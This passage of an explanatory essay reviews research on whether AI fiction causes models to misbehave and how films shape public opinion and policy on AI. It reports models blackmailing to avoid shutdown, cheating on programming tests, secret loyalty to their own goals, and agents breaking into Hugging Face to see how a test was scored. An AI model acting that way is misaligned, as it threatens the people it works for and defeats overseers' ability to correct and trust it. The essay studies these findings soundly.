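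That collection mixed fiction with other documents, but a separate comparison suggests how much the stories contributed. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In many of these stories, an AI handled a difficult conversation calmly. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the calmness mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

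These results show that stories can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They didn't train a version of Claude without science fiction to test this, and a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

Another of their experiments shows this, because it worked without any stories about AI. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of practice on situations resembling the tests, which had cut it from 22 percent to about 1 percent, averaged over three tests. A smaller set of examples in which the model simply behaved well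 brought the rate down only to 15 percent, while a set in which it also explained its values brought it down to about 3 percent.

The case against the second hypothesis also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues reject it partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But they ran that stage on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence about whether rewarding a model for results in programming or other work could make it more ruthless. The researchers also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

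Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Anthropic study, got similar results with two open models from the Qwen family. They used documents explaining a set of principles, including Buddhist ideas about impermanence meant to make a model less attached to its own survival. Combined with examples of good conversations, these documents reduced misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail test from 68 percent to 5 percent in one model and from 54 percent to 7 percent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. These results fit the view that the safety training had gaps, but the material that filled them didn't have to be fiction.

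A low score on the blackmail test can also mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

### Training models on different libraries

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models behind today's leading chatbots, but training each one from scratch cost only about $35,000.

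They measured misalignment with 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from material on AI safety, including *AI 2027*.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with material about AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The documents were written in formats such as research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries. They covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, all drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions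 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations the documents covered.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the last column, the models have been through post-training and have an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text used in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
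|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect among the four main models. The effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answers to situations it had seen.

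The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them throughout pretraining raised misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions. Each question has two answers, so 51 percent is about what random guessing would produce. After post-training the effect reversed, and the model trained on the most examples of bad AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, cautionary tales might help post-training steer a model away from the behaviour they describe.

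This reversal didn't happen when the researchers added the bad examples at the end of pretraining. That model made misaligned choices 74 percent of the time, well above chance, and was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. The timing seems to matter a great deal, but the researchers can't clearly explain why.

The result for filtered text doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction, though it seems to be the best evidence that such stories make AI systems behave worse. Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 percent when the model was trained on less text about AI, but most of the text removed wasn't fiction. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including any document that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It removed a report of a public meeting about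 military ethics, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common reasons for rejection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's warnings and ordinary news may each have contributed as much to the 14-point difference as *The Terminator* did.

Tice and colleagues also separately trained models on stories with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents written for specific dilemmas. The researchers suspect that too much of fiction is plot and scenery, or that such small models couldn't apply the lesson to a new setting. Anthropic got better results from stories, but it used more capable models and stories written to show how an AI reasons. The two studies also used different tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

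### A test on a larger model

OpenAI tested whether these effects persist in a model closer to a commercial system. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, one on the same number of bad examples, and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics, programming and other problems. OpenAI left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the examples.

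On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. The version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad examples got similar scores on five of seven conversation tests. The version trained on bad examples did better on one, which tested concern for human well-being. All three versions had about the same average score when they worked as agents, for instance on programming tasks they could complete only by cheating.

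In the remaining conversation test, which involved blackmail, the version trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. This fits Anthropic's account fairly well, since the test's affair, threat and deadline resemble a story more than most programming tasks do. But the version trained on bad examples still behaved better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have made the models more alert to it.

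OpenAI's result is a good reason to doubt that a few hundred thousand documents will determine how a capable agent behaves. It doesn't show that science fiction has no effect, because standard pretraining had already exposed all three versions to these stories, so OpenAI measured the effect of adding more.

### Human characters count too

*Story Imprinting* tested whether a chatbot picks up habits from stories that contain no machines. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser responds with friendly advice that is subtly harmful. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. Before the training, the rate after insults was 0.3 percent.

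The model learned most from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. When users told the model not to do something, it copied the helpful characters about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive ones about 10 percent. It also copied characters with Yale sweatshirts or other signs of an elite university more than twice as often as otherwise identical characters from less famous universities.

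In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people. If that holds up, the popular idea that killer-robot films lead models to misbehave is too narrow, because stories about people may do so too. A fictional human adviser who is courteous and well-informed but betrays someone might be a worse influence than an obviously hostile machine like Skynet. HAL would be a bad influence on either view, since it is an AI and is polite and helpful for much of the film.

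These stories were artificial and concentrated, and the researchers mostly had the model write them out as its own answers. The effect was much weaker in a related experiment that mixed the stories with other text, as real pretraining does. So *Story Imprinting* is good evidence that a model can learn from fictional people, but weak evidence of how much today's models have learned from novels.

### What a match with a story is worth

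Self-fulfilling misalignment affects how people should interpret AI behaviour that resembles the old stories. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that capable machines, pursuing almost any goal, will turn on people who get in their way. Then a model blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown, as a story might have predicted. Suppose also that such a match is 80 percent likely if this view is right and 10 percent likely if it is wrong.

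In 100 cases like this, the fear would be sound in 20, and 16 of those would produce a match. Of the other 80, 8 would produce a match. The fear is sound in 16 of the 24 matches, so a match should raise the person's belief from 20 percent to 67 percent.

Now suppose the model was trained on thousands of stories about machines that resist being switched off. It might imitate them even if the fear is unsound, so the chance of a match in the unsound cases rises from 10 percent to, say, 60 percent. Then 48 of the 80 unsound cases produce a match, and only 16 of the 64 matches come from cases where the fear is sound. A match should therefore raise belief in the fear from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

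| Chance of a match if the fear is unsound | Belief after seeing a match |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 25% |

All these numbers are invented, and the right row depends on the behaviour. The blackmail test probably belongs near the bottom, because the scenario reads like fiction and training on different text changed the results so much. Cheating on a programming task probably belongs higher up, because few novelists have written about it and OpenAI found that examples of good and bad AIs made little difference to it on average. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored weren't following any famous plot either. But pretraining text also includes technical papers about AI systems that cheat, so some chance of imitation remains.

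The cleanest way to avoid this problem would be to test a capable agent trained without any text about misaligned AI. If it still resorted to blackmail, it couldn't be imitating stories about misaligned AI, though it might have learned from stories about human blackmailers. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a first step, but it could only choose between two written answers and was too small to carry out a plan.

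Harmful behavior that an AI system learned from stories is weaker evidence for the theory behind fears of AI, but it is no less dangerous. If an agent with access to a company's email threatens to expose a manager's affair, the manager is in the same trouble whether the agent worked out the threat from its goal or learned it from a thriller. Developers who see a model do this in a test learn something about that model, even if they learn almost nothing about machines in general.

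The remedy depends on the cause. If a model learned the behaviour from text, other text may change it, as happened with blackmail in Anthropic's experiments. But if the behaviour follows from having a goal and being good at planning, better stories may only hide it until the goal becomes harder to reach by honest means. None of these studies gives developers a strong reason to remove the old stories from the training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both made little further difference after post-training.

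## What the stories do to public judgement and policy

Nobody can control which films voters and politicians have already watched in the way that developers can control a language model's training data. Critics of the stories worry that people who get their ideas about AI from films judge it badly. To show this, researchers would need to find that fiction changes people's opinions about AI and makes those opinions less accurate. Most studies have tested only whether opinions change.

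### What people take from films

In a 2018 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said that stories about AI tend towards extremes, in which machines either satisfy every human desire or enslave and destroy people. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who co-wrote the report, later surveyed about 300 works and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, machines might free people from work but might also leave them with nothing useful to do.

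People seem to find their fears about AI much easier to picture than their hopes. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half of them before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. The students described bad futures with plots, such as a war between humans and robots, but their good futures were mostly smart homes and machines that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

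But the students didn't treat the films as forecasts. Two called science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems. They typically put the dramatic scenarios 100 to 200 years away. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that people remember films as if they were history, though students may be more careful in an interview than among friends.

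The interviews can't show that films caused the imagination gap. All the students had grown up surrounded by these stories, so there was no comparison group, and a pleasant future may be hard to describe anyway because so little goes wrong in it. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot, so films could make the public too relaxed about AI as well as too frightened.

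The study that comes closest to testing accuracy is a survey of 1,222 Americans from the spring of 2020. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac et al., 2022) found that people who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots or AI lovers than AI systems that take jobs or watch people. This looks like a mistake, since governments and companies were already using AI for surveillance. But the films may not have caused it, because someone who already expects a robot apocalypse is likely to find *The Terminator* realistic. The expectation of AI lovers has also held up fairly well, since some people now form romantic attachments to chatbots.

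### Experiments on fear

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether thinking about films affects people's views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In the 2018 study, which they describe on the politics website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on the weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. To separate cause from coincidence, they randomly chose half the sample to answer the questions about films first, so that these people had killer robots in mind when they gave their views.

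In the sample as a whole, this reminder made no significant difference. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not either, which agrees with an earlier survey by Carpenter. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions, but not how many films people had watched. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so their stronger opposition doesn't show that films changed their minds. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, but it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common. Even a real effect wouldn't mean that fans had worse judgement, since many AI researchers oppose these weapons too.

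In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how pictures affect support for AI. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly added a sentence about how AI could improve lives, a sentence about how it could end humanity, both or neither. They also showed participants either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains (Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Marvel's Ultron). Participants then answered questions about their support for AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

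The pictures had no significant effect alone, but they had a small one when combined with the sentences. Across sixteen groups of about 120 people each, average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film villains with the warning to 2.70 among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence. With groups this size, chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest averages, so the gap of 0.48 probably exaggerates the pictures' effect.

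Glancing at Skynet's logo is also very different from watching films over a lifetime. The people who saw no picture had probably heard of the Terminator too, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) followed the same panel of Americans until October 2020 for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, and found that science-fiction viewing predicted changes in support for AI only in combination with other influences, such as technology news.

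Films can also make people friendlier to machines. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connection to such robots, and those who felt more connection were more willing to use them. The researchers randomly assigned only the film, so these last two links could have other causes.

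A real incident may persuade people more than a film. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in the summer of 2026. Its July script argued that an AI catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the argument with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says participants began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

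In these groups, the incident seems to have made the films feel relevant, rather than the other way round. But the August script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted the references, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. Engagious gives no sample sizes and was looking for arguments for regulation, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Skynet and the pool of worry

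A film could also do harm by drawing concern away from something else. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) take the word "charismatic" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for people others credit with superhuman powers. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered.

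Agar and Vilaça distinguish two reasons people come to worry more about a threat. One is new evidence. If scientists found that a fungus lethal to insects had begun to infect mice, it would make sense to worry more about it. The other is anything that raises worry without adding evidence, such as *The Last of Us*, a television series in which such a fungus destroys civilisation. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If they do, worry about Skynet leaves less for duller dangers such as climate change, their main example.

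Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they have not estimated how much worry superintelligence deserves. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether *The Terminator* has made people worry too much or brought them closer to the right amount. They accept that a film can push people in the right direction. They think *The Day After Tomorrow* helped by making climate change more charismatic, even though it shows an abrupt ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously.

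Their argument also depends on the pool of worry being finite. Many people make a similar assumption about AI. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. If worry is finite, the doomsday headlines should have made people less concerned about the immediate harms.

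The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
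| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the only significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. If anything, these results fit the view in the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that concern about one danger of AI usually adds to concern about others.

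People also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read, so Skynet doesn't seem to dominate their thinking. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise argue, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, but their result is less convenient for campaigners who talk mainly about extinction.

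This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but it doesn't rule out other versions. The participants read a few headlines once, which is not the same as watching a film. A person can also raise one rating from 6 to 7 without lowering any other, whereas a committee that spends an hour on one danger can't spend that hour on another. In the passage that Agar and Vilaça quote, Elke Weber refers to a limited amount of *attention*. To test that, researchers would have to count what newspapers print, what legislators debate and what funders pay for. They would also have to look beyond AI, since Agar and Vilaça are mainly worried about neglect of climate change. Heffernan makes a separate charge, that the rogue machine takes the blame for what companies do, and none of these ratings measures blame.

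### From frightening stories to laws

One argument in American legal scholarship is that legislators should allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before they make decisions about AI. On this argument, decades of films and television series about computers that rebel and kill have encouraged audiences to see AI negatively, and some of the same people are now considering proposals for a pause in AI development, a moratorium or a federal agency that would license advanced systems. A pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licences may discourage innovation and make a country less competitive.

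The argument is weak where it claims that watching films leads people to want heavy regulation. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, pictures of Skynet barely affected support for AI, which included opinions on whether to ban it altogether. Engagious found that participants favoured six specific policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The evidence so far would justify only a small correction by legislators for the films' influence. The point about pauses may well be right, but it would apply equally if voters had got the idea from a physicist. The same preference for existing arrangements would make it hard to restrict a technology once companies and customers depended on it.

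Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that warnings of AI catastrophe in general, most of which now come from scientists and companies, are already creating "political lock-in effects". They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. One of their examples of lock-in is a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Another is the California bill on harms from models that do not exist yet.

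These examples show that the narrative has reached politicians, but not that it has caused lock-in, which would mean that later politicians could not easily undo its effects. A speech is not binding, and California's governor vetoed the bill. Bareis and colleagues also list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is odd, because he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone. Their better point is that regulators should judge whether a given catastrophe is plausible by asking what would have to be true about AI systems, and about the companies and infrastructure around them, before it could happen. People who take the danger seriously could ask the same question.

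### Three decisions with a story behind them

Average opinion may matter less for policy than what a few powerful people happen to watch. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer, which nearly starts a nuclear war because it treats the war as a game. President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983. Days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on government computer security.

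The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed this episode in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). The film fairly clearly prompted Reagan's question, but its influence on the directive is less certain, because officials who already knew about the problem had fifteen months to shape it. The concern about intruders was sound, as hackers have broken into government computers many times since. The directive did not address the film's other danger, a machine that starts a war by itself.

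The film was right about intruders partly because its writers had asked an expert. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who advised the government, told them that their plot was plausible. He had warned in 1967 that people could break into computers that others reached over telephone lines. Ware had been giving this warning for sixteen years by the time the president learned of the risk from the film and asked about it.

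The case of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is much weaker. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which manipulates digital information and deceives the people hunting it. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David, and in October 2023 he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

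That remark is nearly all the evidence for the link, and it suggests that Biden was already worried. The White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July, the month the film came out, so the film probably changed very little. It is still partly unclear whether the concern was sound. AI agents have since deceived strangers and broken into computers, but none has done anything on the Entity's scale. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

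The scientist Leo Szilard kept his patent on the chain reaction secret because he had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, and his concern about such weapons proved justified. The evidence that the novel influenced him is mainly his own recollection many years later, but a 1934 letter in which he recommended part of it to a British industrialist supports his account. The secrecy probably had little effect on history. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 without the patent, and French physicists published evidence in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, although Szilard had begged them not to.

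Two of these three concerns proved sound and the third may have been, but this doesn't show that frightening stories generally give good advice, because people are more likely to retell such cases when the fear came true. Suppose stories have influenced 100 decisions, and the concern was sound in 20 of them. Suppose also that writers record 10 of those 20 cases but only 2 of the other 80, because false alarms are less interesting to write about. The concern would then be sound in 10 of the 12 published cases, or 83 percent, even though the true figure is 20 percent.

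A complete list would not solve the problem either. Someone would have to judge what each leader would have done without the story, and Biden would probably have done much the same. The list would also omit dangers that no film had drawn attention to, so it could not show what leaders missed by learning from films.

### Commissioning better stories

Some people who dislike the existing stories are funding new ones. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes two such projects involving the Future of Life Institute. The institute's Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, such as one in which a central AI distributes goods fairly. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures programme, says that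 when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

The contest's winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, and it begins with a murder. Even writers who enter a contest for hopeful futures need something to go wrong, which is good-story bias again. An organisation with a policy in mind will choose stories that suit that policy, and the institute has commissioned frightening fiction too. In 2017 it worked with Stuart Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, as part of a campaign against autonomous weapons.

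People also disagree about which stories are missing. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories distract the public from what AI can currently do, which suggests a need for more realistic ones. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias, because their students could extend present conveniences but couldn't imagine a differently organised society. They also recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This is more demanding than watching a film, because participants have to explain how the good future comes about.

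Nobody has yet shown that commissioned fiction improves anyone's judgement of AI. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments in which researchers simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, assign people to different versions of it and measure what they think and do. A similar experiment could have people read a hopeful story, a frightening one or none, then ask them questions with known answers, such as what AI agents did and failed to do in a recent incident. Rahwan and colleagues admit that such work faces serious threats to its validity, and people may well behave differently in a simulated future than in a real one.
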